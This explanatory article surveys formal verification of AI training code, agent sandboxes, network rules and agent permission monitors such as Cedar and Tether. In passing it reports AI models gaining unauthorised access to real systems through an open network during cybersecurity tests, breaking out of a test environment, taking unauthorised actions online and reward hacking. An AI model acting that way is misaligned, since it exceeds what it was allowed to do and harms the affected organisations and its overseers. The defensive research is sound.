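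One bug in Amazon's software rearranged an array wrongly without changing its size. For example, if an array has the rows [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6], refilling three rows of two in reading order gives [1, 2], [3, 4] and [5, 6], while swapping rows and columns gives [1, 4], [2, 5] and [3, 6]. Both results have three rows of two, so a check of the dimensions can't distinguish them. Scalify tracks which original position each number came from.

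Many layers of a model have the same structure, so Scalify reuses its work on one layer for the others. It checked the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has 126 layers, in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on this model, but TrainVerify's published evaluation reports 8 hours. The two tools' times are not directly comparable, because Scalify checked graphs for running a finished model on 32 processor cores, without gradients or an optimizer, while TrainVerify checked graphs for a full training step on thousands of chips. Zulkifli and colleagues say their method would also work for training, but they had no tool to export the training graphs.

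If Scalify's rules are correct, a pass is reliable. A failure is less informative, because the rules may lack a step needed to verify correct code. The team wrote 25 general rules by hand, and users have to trust about 6,500 lines of rules and supporting definitions. A pass can't rule out software bugs as the cause of a model's poor performance, although the team suggests it can. Some of the bugs the team lists, such as two operations running in the wrong order, never appear in the graph.

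### Finding the rules during the check

Handwritten rules work well when a framework splits its own model in a few standard ways, but less well for comparing two frameworks whose programmers wrote the same model differently. Zhan, Xia, Hu and colleagues built Emerge, a tool that discovers rules as it runs (*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, 2026). They used it to compare Hugging Face's Transformers, a library of reference versions of models, with vLLM, which runs models faster.

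Emerge runs both versions on the same input and looks for tensors with nearly equal values. If no existing rule explains a match, it proposes a new one, in the most general form it can find, and checks it. In one case, Transformers cut an array into pieces 512 numbers wide, while vLLM cut it into three equal pieces. The two methods give the same result when the array is 3 × 512 = 1,536 numbers wide, so the rule includes that condition. Emerge can then reuse the rule in later layers.

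Matching values alone could mislead, because the buggy two-device calculation would match the correct one if the bias were 0. But Emerge also checks a proposed rule on other values, and any substantial nonzero bias would expose the error. One rule it found for dividing a layer between two devices would correctly fix the error by giving the bias to the first device and 0 to the second.

Emerge proves a rule with an SMT solver if it can, and otherwise tests it on random inputs. Across five models, the solver proved 64 of 86 rule instances, and the other 22 passed the tests but were not proved. Many of those 22 involve attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, because vLLM implements it as a single kernel that the solver can't analyse. Zhan and colleagues observed no wrong results from the tested rules, but an equivalence that depends on one of them is well tested but not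 proved.

Emerge also covers only the code that its inputs reach, so it missed two known bugs in branches that didn't run. But it found eight new bugs, and developers confirmed all of them. In one, both libraries ignored a GPT-2 setting that controls the scale of attention if the user chose certain faster kernels.

| Tool | Versions compared | Largest model | Time | Known bugs caught | New faults |
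|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | single-device and distributed training | 671 billion parameters | 9 hours | 14 of 14 | 3 types |
| Scalify | single-device and distributed running | 405 billion | under 3 minutes | 17 of 19 | 5 |
| Emerge | two libraries' code for running a model | 12 billion | under 6 minutes | 10 of 13 | 8 |

Each team chose its own set of known bugs, so the scores don't rank the tools.

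### Rounding, compilers and kernels

A training step can be proved correct for real numbers and still do almost nothing on a real chip. Wen and colleagues describe a run that stored its weights in a 16-bit format and set the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, to 0.000005. Of the sampled weights that one step should have changed, 92% kept their old value, and the loss looked normal. Values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart in this format, so adding 0.000005 to a weight of 0.01 rounds back to the old weight.

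*FlashProve-Next* (2026), which concerns running models rather than training them, treats exact equality and rounding as separate problems. It uses Lean to prove that some ways of dividing the work leave the exact result unchanged. For rounding, it gives each block of the calculation an error bound and a list of permitted ways to carry it out. Staying within these limits is a more realistic goal than exact equality, but somebody has to choose bounds tight enough to catch real faults.

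The compiler can introduce errors even when the graph is right. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. One involved the compiler for Google's TPU chips. When the software looked for the most probable next tokens, the compiled code ran some steps at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. The steps could therefore give different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out. When engineers removed a workaround for this, they exposed another compiler fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the top candidates. The method returned wrong results only for certain batch sizes and settings. Anthropic switched to an exact method.

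These bugs affected Claude's answers to users, not its training. But training uses similar compilers, and in reinforcement learning, software of this kind also generates the answers that the reward code scores. A proof about the graph would not have caught the fault, because the graph specified the correct computation.

The trusted computing base of such a proof is therefore large, including the compiler, the kernels, the communication software and the chips. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes a training framework that makes part of this trusted base explicit. The framework checks how the model's tensors are laid out across devices, but it does not check what happens inside a custom kernel that a programmer has declared "opaque".

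Kernels are small enough to verify one at a time. *LARK* (2026) describes using AI models and Lean to verify kernels that AI has written, with a spending limit of $50 to $200 per attempt. A company could therefore afford to verify the few kernels that perform most of the computation in a training run. It would still need a model of the chip and would have to repeat the proof when a kernel changed.

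### Properties of data code

Data code mostly handles identifiers, lists and whole numbers, so its properties can be exact. Plumbline already checks every row of its sample datasets against the model's official format, covering both the tokens and which of them count towards the loss. Its exact checks were the first to catch 11 of the 12 problems Wen and colleagues found in this area. A proof could extend such a check from the sampled rows to every possible row.

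Another useful property is that excluded records, such as private documents or the questions of a later exam, never enter training:

```
for every batch B and every record r in B:
    the identifier of r is not on the exclusion list
```

It is much better to establish which records a model will be trained on beforehand than to investigate later. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes fundamental limits on determining from a trained model whether its training data included a particular record.

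A program that never produced a batch would satisfy this property, so the specification should also require each pass through the data to use every permitted record exactly once, even if the program restarts. Some of the restart faults that Wen and colleagues found lost the program's position in the data, which could make it repeat or skip records. The proof also has to cover every route by which a record can reach a batch.

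Even then, a copy of an excluded document under another identifier would get through. Comparing contents would catch exact copies but not paraphrases, which nobody has defined precisely. The proof also would not show that the permitted records are accurate, useful or free of text that an attacker planted.

### Properties of reward code

Several properties of reward code are narrow enough to prove:

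- Each score goes to the answer that earned it, even when the program scores thousands of answers in parallel.
- The score always lies within its declared range.
- A crash or timeout in the scoring program never counts as success.
- If the task has tests, an answer gets full marks only when it passes all of them.

A mistake in the first property could easily go unnoticed. If the program shifted the list of scores by one place, each answer would receive the reward for the answer next to it, and training would continue without reporting an error.

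None of these properties shows that the reward measures what people wanted. Suppose a model has to write a sorting function and gets a reward of 1 if the function passes ten tests. A proof could show that the reward code gives 1 exactly when all ten pass. But the model could still earn that reward by writing a function that recognises the ten inputs and returns stored answers, and so learn to cheat even though the reward code is correct.

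For a sorting task, developers could require a proof that the function meets the full sorting specification, instead of requiring it to pass ten tests. Nobody can write such a specification for a task like giving good medical advice, so a person or another neural network has to judge the answers. A proof can then establish only that the training program records each judgement correctly and applies it to the right answer.

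## What can be proved about the sandboxes that hold AI agents?

A sandbox should stop an AI agent from reading or changing anything outside it, except in ways its operators allow. Amazon has a machine-checked proof of much of this for the part of its cloud that keeps virtual machines apart. Proofs about WebAssembly compilers, the Linux kernel and Amazon's Firecracker cover narrower properties. None of these proofs covers the network settings, which were at fault in the cybersecurity tests Anthropic reported in 2026.

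### Five layers

An agent acts by running programs. Up to five layers separate those programs from everything else:

| Layer | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language runtime | keeps a program inside its own block of memory | Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly |
| Operating system kernel | controls access to files, devices and other programs | Linux |
| Virtual machine monitor | runs a whole operating system on simulated hardware | Firecracker |
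| Hardware | enforces the memory limits that the software sets | the processor |
| Network configuration | controls which machines the sandbox can contact | firewall rules |

Many sandboxes use only some of these. If an agent gets past the runtime, the kernel may still stop it, but an agent with an open internet connection can reach systems outside the sandbox without getting past either.

### Noninterference

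The usual definition of isolation is noninterference, which means that whatever happens inside the sandbox, an outside observer sees the same thing. Write s ~ t if the states s and t look the same to that observer, and next(s) for the state one step after s. Then noninterference is:

```
for all states s and t:
    if s ~ t, then next(s) ~ next(t)
```

If two runs start out looking the same to the observer, they still look the same after one step, and therefore after two, and so on, so the observer can never tell which run is happening.

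Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains the idea with a machine that has a public register, which the observer can read, and a private one. Here are two programs for such a machine:

```
Program A:   if private = 1:  public := 1
Program B:   public := private;  public := 0
```

Suppose public starts at 0. Program A leaves it at 0 if private is 0 and changes it to 1 if private is 1, so the observer learns the secret and noninterference fails. Program B ends with public at 0 in both cases, so it satisfies noninterference if the observer can look only after it has finished. An observer who could look between its two instructions would see the secret. Whether a program satisfies noninterference therefore depends on what the observer can see, and according to a primer from Microsoft, a real attacker may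 also see how long a program takes.

Strict noninterference would make an agent useless, since nobody could receive its answers. A practical definition therefore allows declared channels. If two runs look the same from outside at the start and send the same messages through those channels, they must look the same from outside throughout.

A sandbox needs noninterference in both directions. The agent inside must not be able to affect anything outside, where the observer is the rest of the world, or to learn outside secrets, where the observer is the agent itself.

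### Compilers for WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format for programs that a computer's owner doesn't trust. A WebAssembly program is allowed to use only its own block of memory, and a compiler turns it into machine code that must enforce this limit. The compiler is therefore part of the sandbox, because if it gets an address calculation wrong, a program may be able to read or write memory outside that block.

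Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, relies on a compiler called Cranelift. *CLIR* (2026) describes how Cranelift's developers keep its translation rules in separate files for each type of processor. Each rule maps a pattern in the program to machine instructions. A simplified rule for Arm processors might be:

```
x + c   becomes   one "add constant" instruction,   if 0 <= c <= 4095
```

The condition is necessary because the instruction has only 12 bits for the constant. To verify the rule, an SMT solver has to show that the two sides give the same result for all values of x and c that meet the condition.

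In *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection*, VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues (2024) used a tool called Crocus to check the rules that translate WebAssembly 1.0's integer operations into Arm instructions. Crocus reproduced three known bugs, one with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10, and found two new ones. A newer verifier covers nearly all the Arm rules that core WebAssembly needs. In *The new rule verifier* (January 2026), Jang asked Cranelift's developers whether they planned to adopt it, noting that it can handle rules that Crocus can't, such as those that stop a program on an error.

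The translation rules are only one stage of the compiler. Another stage decides which values to keep in the processor's few registers, and a mistake there could overwrite an address. *TrustMee* (2026), which describes a system that runs untrusted code in Wasmtime, notes that a symbolic checker validates this stage during continuous fuzzing. This checking covers only the programs the fuzzer has tried. *TrustMee* also cites the verified translation rules as a reason to trust Cranelift. But Crocus's results are about Arm, and the system runs Cranelift on x86 processors, where the paper counts two earlier flaws that could have let a program escape the sandbox.

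Wasmtime's developers fixed 12 security flaws in April 2026 (Crichton, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09*, 2026). Two were critical and could have let a program escape the sandbox. One was in the Cranelift compiler's translation for Arm, and the other involved a different compiler, Winch. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) credits AI tools with finding a significant set of vulnerabilities in three weeks.

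The Cranelift flaw affected few users. Julia's *Wasmtime*, an advisory for users of the Julia programming language, explains that the flaw required 64-bit WebAssembly memories and that a protection enabled by default blocked it. WebAssembly 1.0 has only 32-bit memories, so the flaw appears to lie outside what VanHattum and colleagues set out to prove. Each new feature adds rules or new uses of old ones, and someone has to extend the proofs to cover them.

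### Two parsers in the Linux kernel

seL4 has a proof of the whole kernel, but most sandboxes run on Linux, which is thousands of times larger. Nobody has a comparable proof for Linux. Runtime Verification instead picks out small pieces that handle untrusted data.

Klaus (2026), in *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, started with Binder, which carries messages between apps and system services on more than three billion Android devices. Binder's kernel driver has to interpret bytes that any app can send. Its developers rewrote it in Rust, but a Rust program can still panic, or stop because of an error, and a panic in the kernel can bring down the whole device. Binder's maintainer named two properties worth proving: no input from an app can cause a panic, and when the driver cleans up after a message, it releases exactly what it set up.

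Klaus proved the first property for the code that interprets the bytes. For every possible input, this code returns either a valid object or an error code. Existing tools translated the Rust code into Lean, AI provers wrote proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them. The tools couldn't translate one construct, a union, in which the same bytes can represent different types of object. Klaus replaced it with a plain array of 40 bytes and added checks that make compilation fail if the array's layout stops matching the real one. The theorem therefore covers a slightly altered copy of the code. The cleanup property and the rest of the driver were still unproved in August 2026.

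Only about 0.2% of Linux is in Rust, and most of the rest is in C. In *Hardening Linux's C Code*, Klaus (2026) tried a different method for the C code, on the parser that reads a video device's description of itself. That parser had dangerous memory bugs in 2008 and 2024, and attackers used the 2024 one to help unlock phones. The parser goes through the description twice, first to count how much space it needs and then to write the results. In the 2024 bug, it wrote more data than it had counted space for.

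Klaus copied the parser out of the kernel, rewrote it in Rust with help from language models, and ran both versions on the same inputs. After one correction, both gave the same results on all 54,019 of them. Klaus then proved in Lean that the Rust version never counts too little space, which rules out the cause of the 2024 bug. An AI prover had refuted the first version of this lemma by finding a case where a counter overflowed, so Klaus added the missing bounds. A proof that the parser never panics on a well-formed description was still unfinished in August 2026.

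The work also exposed a bug in the kernel's C code. The code calculates the size of a video frame as bits per pixel × width × height / 8, using 32-bit arithmetic:

```
32 × 16,384 × 8,192  =  4,294,967,296  =  2^32,  stored as 0
```

Recording a frame size of zero makes the driver fail later, though it doesn't let anyone write outside the allocated memory. Comparing the two versions couldn't reveal the bug directly, because the Rust version reproduced it. Klaus noticed it while investigating a mismatch caused by compiler settings. Someone else had reported the bug ten days earlier, and by late August Klaus had submitted three patches for it.

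The proofs about the parser don't yet protect anyone's computer, because Linux still runs the C version. They would if the kernel's developers adopted the rewrite.

### Firecracker and the Kani checker

A virtual machine simulates a complete computer with its own operating system, so a program that takes over that operating system must still escape the virtual machine. Firecracker is the virtual machine monitor used by AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs customers' code on shared machines.

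Firecracker's developers use Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust. The programmer writes a harness that looks like a unit test but leaves the inputs unspecified, and Kani checks it for every input the harness allows. The Kani project's blog (Kani, 2023) describes about seven months of work on Firecracker. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) report in *Kani* that Firecracker now has 34 harnesses, which take 21 minutes and run on every code change.

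These harnesses check two components. One is the rate limiter, which keeps a virtual machine from using more than its share of the disk or network. Tokens accumulate over time, and each operation uses some. The harnesses check that no machine exceeds its limit in any one-second interval. This is difficult to test because the result depends on exactly when the program reads the clock. For the proof, the developers replaced the clock with one that can return any sequence of times that never goes backwards. AWS's *How Open Source Projects are Using Kani to Write Better Software* reports five bugs in the rate limiter. The most significant was a rounding error that let a machine exceed its limit by up to 0.01%, or about 10 kilobytes a second on a limit of 100 megabytes a second.

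The other component handles virtual devices, such as disks, through memory that Firecracker shares with the virtual machine. A hostile program can write anything there, so the harness allows that memory to hold any values and checks that Firecracker follows one section of the standard for such devices. Kani found that a bad memory address from the virtual machine could crash Firecracker at startup. The developers fixed all six bugs.

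A tool's limits can lead engineers to prove a weaker property, as happened with a small function in the rate limiter. The function computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which takes at most 93 passes through a loop for 64-bit numbers. When Delmas and colleagues used Kani to explore every pass, it didn't finish within an hour. When they supplied a loop invariant, it took about half a second. But the solver couldn't derive that the function's result divides both inputs, so they proved only that the result is positive. The invariant does imply the stronger property, though Kani didn't check that implication.

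These are useful checks on two exposed components, but they don't prove that Firecracker isolates its virtual machines. In April 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) disclosed a flaw, reported by Anthropic, in an optional way of connecting virtual devices. The flaw could let someone with full control of a virtual machine crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, run code on the host. The option is off by default, no Amazon service was affected, and newer versions fix the flaw. Kani's 2023 work on devices had covered one section of the standard, so it couldn't guarantee the safety of everything else that touches the same shared memory.

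### A proof of isolation in Amazon's cloud

The proof for Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine covers isolation itself. The engine became generally available in June 2026 on cloud machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, where it is always on.

Amazon made the proof feasible by separating the code that enforces isolation (the engine) from the rest of its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The hypervisor still determines which machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It has to send requests to the engine, which checks each one. John Rushby proposed this design in 1981 and called it a separation kernel.

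The engineers wrote the engine in a subset of Rust and proved it correct in Isabelle, the proof assistant also used to verify seL4. The models and proofs come to 330,000 lines, up from the 260,000 that Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* reported in December 2025. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an ordinary laptop can recheck about a quarter of a million lines in half an hour, so the team can repeat the check often.

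Each request has a contract that specifies what changes and what stays the same. For example, a virtual processor may send the engine a request to switch it on, although it must already be on to send one. The contract requires the engine to return an "already on" error and leave everything else unchanged. Amazon also proved that the code always finishes and never causes a memory or runtime error.

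The proof of confidentiality uses noninterference, which means that if two states look the same to a customer, they must still look the same after the same operation. Suppose the engine gave a customer memory that still held another customer's password. Two states that differed only in the password would look the same to the new customer before the transfer and different afterwards, so the proof would fail. The engine prevents this by wiping memory before reuse. The integrity theorem is that operations on one virtual machine don't affect the private state of another. Together, the two theorems mean that an agent in a virtual machine can't read or change its neighbours' private state through the operations the proof covers.

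Mulligan's announcement described functional correctness "for all operations". In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues list more precisely what the proof covers: the main requests for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility requests and some of the code that handles memory faults and other interruptions. It doesn't yet cover PCI device management or the virtual interrupt controller. PCI is the standard connection for network cards, disks and the chips that run AI models, so this gap matters for AI workloads.

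Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof assumes the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until then, customers have to rely on Amazon's account of what it proved.

### Why the network rules need their own proof

A separation kernel enforces isolation, but its operators choose what to isolate. If they connect a virtual machine to the internet by mistake, the verified kernel will correctly implement that configuration.

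In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Anthropic also faults the models for acting recklessly, but believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

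The models used an open connection and didn't have to break the sandbox, so even a perfect proof of the sandbox's code wouldn't have helped. The missing guarantee was about reachability, or which machines can send data to which others:

```
for every machine m that the agent can use,
for every destination d and every packet of data p:
    if the rules let p travel from m to d,
    then d is inside the sandbox or on the approved list
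```

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that, by default, a cybersecurity test should allow only one outside connection, to the model's own API, the service through which the test communicates with the model. The approved list would then have one entry. Suppose that a test has these rules:

```
agent's machine   ->  model API         allowed
agent's machine   ->  target machine    allowed
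agent's machine   ->  internet          blocked
target machine    ->  internet          allowed
```

The agent is supposed to break into the target machine, so it may end up controlling that machine. An engineer who tried to open a website from the agent's machine would see the connection fail and might conclude that the test was isolated. A reachability check starts with the agent's machine, adds everything the rules let that machine reach, then adds everything reachable from those additions, and so on. It adds the API and the target machine, then the internet, which the target machine can reach. The internet isn't on the approved list, so the check fails and reports the path.

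If the engineer deletes the last rule, the check reaches only the agent's machine, the target and the API. This set is an invariant because no rule lets the agent's machine or the target connect to anything outside it. The check doesn't follow connections beyond the API, so it assumes that the API won't forward traffic elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

Real rules also depend on addresses, port numbers and protocols. In IPv4, these take up 104 bits of each packet, so there are about 2 × 10^31 combinations. An SMT solver can search all of them at once for any packet the rules would let out. This is among the easiest useful proofs about a sandbox, because the specification is short, the state is discrete, and the rules are much simpler than a kernel.

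The specification should also require that the agent's machine can reach the API, so that a configuration that blocks everything fails the check. The check should read the rules from the running system, because a document or a prompt can be wrong about them. Anthropic recommends verifying the configuration before every evaluation. If anything can change the rules during a run, each change needs a check too.

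The proof assumes that firewalls and other network software enforce the rules correctly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw. A proof about the rules can't exclude such a flaw, but a proof about the faulty software might have done so if it had covered the right property. A security proof for a sandbox should therefore cover both the configuration and the code that enforces it.

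### Side channels, tools and people

Programs on the same processor share internal resources, such as fast temporary memory, so one program can sometimes infer from timing what another is doing. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), by researchers including some at Microsoft, points out that processors' isolation features typically don't account for such leaks, known as side channels, so developers have to patch software as people discover new attacks. The researchers built a tool that stress-tests the boundaries between virtual machines, the kernel and ordinary programs, which can find leaks but can't prove that none remain. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues, 2023) studies the same kind of attack on Firecracker.

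Sharing less hardware reduces the risk. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes limiting how much customers share critical resources. An operator who is very worried about an agent could give it a separate computer, away from other workloads it might spy on. That would cost more, and the agent would still share the network.

Operators also give agents tools on purpose, and these count as declared channels in a proof of isolation. In a separate incident in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A reachability proof would still have held, because internet access was approved. Permission policies can narrow what an agent may do with a tool, but the sandbox itself can't distinguish a harmless request from a harmful one when both use a permitted connection.

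People can also carry an agent's output out of the sandbox. A developer may copy a program the agent wrote and run it on an ordinary computer with full internet access. The sandbox may still have met its specification, which allowed the agent to send an answer. Running the program in a second sandbox would contain it only until somebody decides to use it for real work.

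## Can permission checks, monitors and logs be verified?

Operators use permission checks, monitors, logs and human approval to supervise what an agent does inside its sandbox and through its approved tools. Each of these has one part that follows exact rules and another that requires judging what something means. People can specify the rule-following part and prove that its code meets the specification, but they have no such specification for the part that requires judgment.

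| Control | Exact part | Part that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | the code refuses whatever the written rules forbid | whether the rules forbid the right things |
| Monitor | no action goes ahead without a verdict | whether the verdict is right |
| Log | nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed | whether an entry shows wrongdoing |
| Approval step | the action that runs is the one a person approved | whether the person should have approved it |

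An approval step fails if an agent can change a script after a person approves it and before it runs. A program can prevent this by running a saved copy of what the person saw.

### How Cedar makes a decision

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon for writing permissions separately from the rest of a program. Amazon also uses it for AI agents. According to AWS, a gateway between the agents and their tools enforces Cedar policies on all tool traffic that passes through it. The gateway can't check traffic that takes another route.

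A policy permits or forbids certain requests based on who is asking, what they want to do and what it would affect. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a to-do-list program, where one policy lets people do anything with their own lists and another forbids interns to create lists. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does.

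If a policy causes an error, Cedar ignores that policy, which is dangerous when the policy forbids an action. Suppose a policy forbids an agent from deleting any file whose `protected` attribute is true, but somebody typed `pretected`. No file has that attribute, so the policy causes an error, and the agent can delete protected files if another policy permits it. Cedar has a validator to catch such mistakes in advance by comparing each policy with a schema, which lists the attributes of each kind of object.

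### A model in Lean and a program in Rust

Cedar's developers wrote its main components twice, once in Lean and once in Rust. The Lean version, which they call the model, has 1,673 lines and is meant to be easy to read. The Rust version, which applications run, has about 11,600 lines and includes optimisations and helpful error messages.

The developers proved in Lean that a "forbid" always overrides a "permit", that Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. They also proved that every function finishes and that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as the one from the misspelled attribute. Proofs about the validator take up 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof.

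These theorems are about the model. To connect them to the Rust code, the developers generate random policies, data and requests, run them through both the model and the Rust code, and compare the results. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, reports about 100 million comparisons a night. For code without a model, such as the parser, the developers test general properties instead, such as whether printing a policy and reading it back in gives the same policy.

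| Method | Bugs found by 2024 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | 4 | the validator could run forever |
| Random comparison of the two versions | 10 | the Rust code accepted octal numbers in network addresses |
| Random tests of other properties | 11 | the formatter dropped comments |

The octal bug could make a rule apply to a different machine from the one its author meant, because 010 means 8 in octal and 10 in decimal.

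Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. Three needed inputs that the generator had failed to produce, three needed malformed policies or schemas, and three were in functions the tests never called. One of the nine was the endless loop in the validator, which the proof work caught. Another was in the Rust code for `in`, the operator that checks whether somebody belongs to a group, so it could have affected access decisions. At 100 million tests a night, random testing would take about 100 nights on average to find a bug that one random input in ten billion triggers, and it would never find one that the generator's inputs can't trigger.

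The developers considered two ways to replace this testing with proof. The first was to write the production version in Lean too and ship the C code that Lean generates from it. But few programmers know Lean, it has few libraries, and debugging could mean reading the generated C. The second was to verify the Rust code directly, but the tools available in 2024 couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library and accepted only certain styles of code. The team would probably have had to rewrite ordinary code for the tools with every release.

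That was a reasonable decision in 2024, but the argument for it has weakened. Klaus's work on Android's message driver relied on tools that translate Rust into Lean, and AI systems now write much of the proof. The part of Cedar that decides requests looks like a good candidate for a full proof because it already has a short, readable specification.

### Does the new policy allow anything extra?

A correct policy engine will faithfully enforce a bad policy. When somebody changes a policy, the main security question is whether the new version allows anything that the old one refused:

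```
is there a request r such that
    new(r) = allow   and   old(r) = refuse ?
```

An SMT solver can answer this for all requests at once, and it gives an example if the answer is yes. Suppose an agent works under three rules:

```
1   permit   reading   any file in /work
2   permit   writing   any file in /work
3   forbid   writing   any file in /work/logs
```

Another agent offers to simplify them. It deletes rule 3 and changes rule 2 to permit writing any file in /work whose name doesn't end in ".log". Two obvious tests pass, because both versions allow writing /work/app.py and refuse writing /work/logs/today.log. The solver looks for a file that meets three conditions:

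```
it is in /work                         (the new rule 2)
its name does not end in ".log"        (the new rule 2)
it is in /work/logs                    (the old rule 3 refused it)
```

The file /work/logs/index.txt meets all three, so the new policy would let the agent alter the index of its own logs. Swapping "old" and "new" in the question gives /work/notes.log, which the agent could write to under the old policy but can't under the new one.

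A better rewrite would make rule 2 permit writing any file in /work that is outside /work/logs. The solver then finds no difference in either direction, so the two policies are equivalent. But if somebody later adds a rule that permits writing any file, the rewritten version will no longer protect the logs, while the old version still will, because its "forbid" overrides the new "permit". People therefore need to repeat the comparison after every change.

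*Cedar* (2024) explains that Amazon balanced the language's features to allow an exact translation into logic. Disselkoen and colleagues add that the resulting problem is decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches an answer. General-purpose languages have no such guarantee. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced similar checks for another policy language, CEL, using the solver Z3. Google is concerned that an AI agent may write a policy that passes the existing tests but fails on other requests, as the rewritten rule about ".log" files did.

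### NVIDIA's policy prover

OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running AI agents with limited access to files, networks and services. NVIDIA says OpenShell enforces these limits from outside the agent's environment. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, September 2026) introduced OpenShell's policy prover, which translates the policy into formulas for Z3. The prover is meant for long-running agents whose permissions need to change as they work, at a scale where human review is no longer workable.

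Its basic check, which Watson calls a containment query, tests whether a second policy allows everything the first one does. The second policy could be the current one or a maximum that a person approved in advance. An operator could then accept requests that stay within the maximum and send the rest to a person.

The method builds on earlier work at Amazon. Watson describes proofs about policies for three of Amazon's cloud services: EC2, which rents out virtual machines; S3, which stores files; and IAM, which manages permissions. For a file store, a useful query is whether the policy lets anyone outside the company read a file.

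The prover has to model every feature that the policies use, or return no answer. If it left out "forbid" rules, for instance, it would report that the three-rule policy already allowed writing to the logs and that deleting rule 3 changed nothing. An experimental version for automatic approval avoids this error by treating policies with deny rules as unsupported.

*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) announced in November 2026 that OpenShell was adopting Cedar. One reason was that comparing Cedar policies is decidable. Another was that Cedar offers a path to temporal policies, in which a decision can depend on earlier events.

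### Tether and the history of a file

An agent can break a rule through steps that each look harmless. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example with a sensitive file, servers.csv, and a harmless one, report.txt:

| Step | Label of report.txt afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload report.txt | public | allow |
| Copy servers.csv over report.txt | sensitive | allow |
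| Upload report.txt | sensitive | refuse |

The two uploads use the same command, so a policy engine that looks only at the current request can't distinguish them. Tether, a policy engine from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, can tell them apart because it labels each file and copies the label whenever data moves.

Amazon's Dogwood instead extends Cedar with rules that depend on the agent's earlier tool calls, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Sistla and colleagues object that such a rule has to list every chain of copies. With three kinds of copying action and chains of up to four copies, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns to list, and the rule would still miss a chain of five. One catch-all rule could cover longer chains, but it would also block harmless uploads. In Tether, a single rule about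 labels covers a chain of any length.

Tether first has to determine what a command does, which is hard for a command like "run this Python script". It runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system and records the system calls, which are requests to the operating system. A proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether then translates the record into actions of 11 kinds, such as read, copy and upload, and submits them to the policy engine. If the engine allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

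The translation is deliberately cautious. If a program reads a.txt and then writes b.txt, Tether counts this as data moving from a.txt to b.txt, even if the program wrote only the date.

### Proved, tested and measured

Sistla and colleagues proved several properties of the policy engine in Lean. Adding a permissive rule can't override an existing refusal, nothing can bypass a policy that another policy requires, and a refused action leaves all labels unchanged. These theorems hold for every policy in Tether's language.

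They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they tested. One is that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local network. Another is that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights. The proofs use invariants, so they cover sequences of any length. An AI model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

The translation from system calls to actions has not been proved correct. If it misses a copy, the label on a file will be wrong and the theorems about labels won't apply to that file. The team tested the translation by generating chains of file operations with known results and carrying them out by many different methods. They also told an AI agent to get past Tether, and its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions. One gap in the early versions involved hard links, which give the same file a second name.

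The team then replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. For comparison, they gave the same runs to Auto Mode, the part of Claude Code in which an AI model reviews commands before they run:

| Monitor | Attacks stopped | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

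The comparison favours Tether, because these runs include only actions that Tether can trace. They leave out database queries and background processes, which Tether can block but can't analyse. They also leave out attacks that break no rule about where data may go, such as a malicious change to a file that the agent may edit. The team also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so Tether may block more harmless work on unfamiliar tasks. Of the 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which Tether counts as reading secret files.

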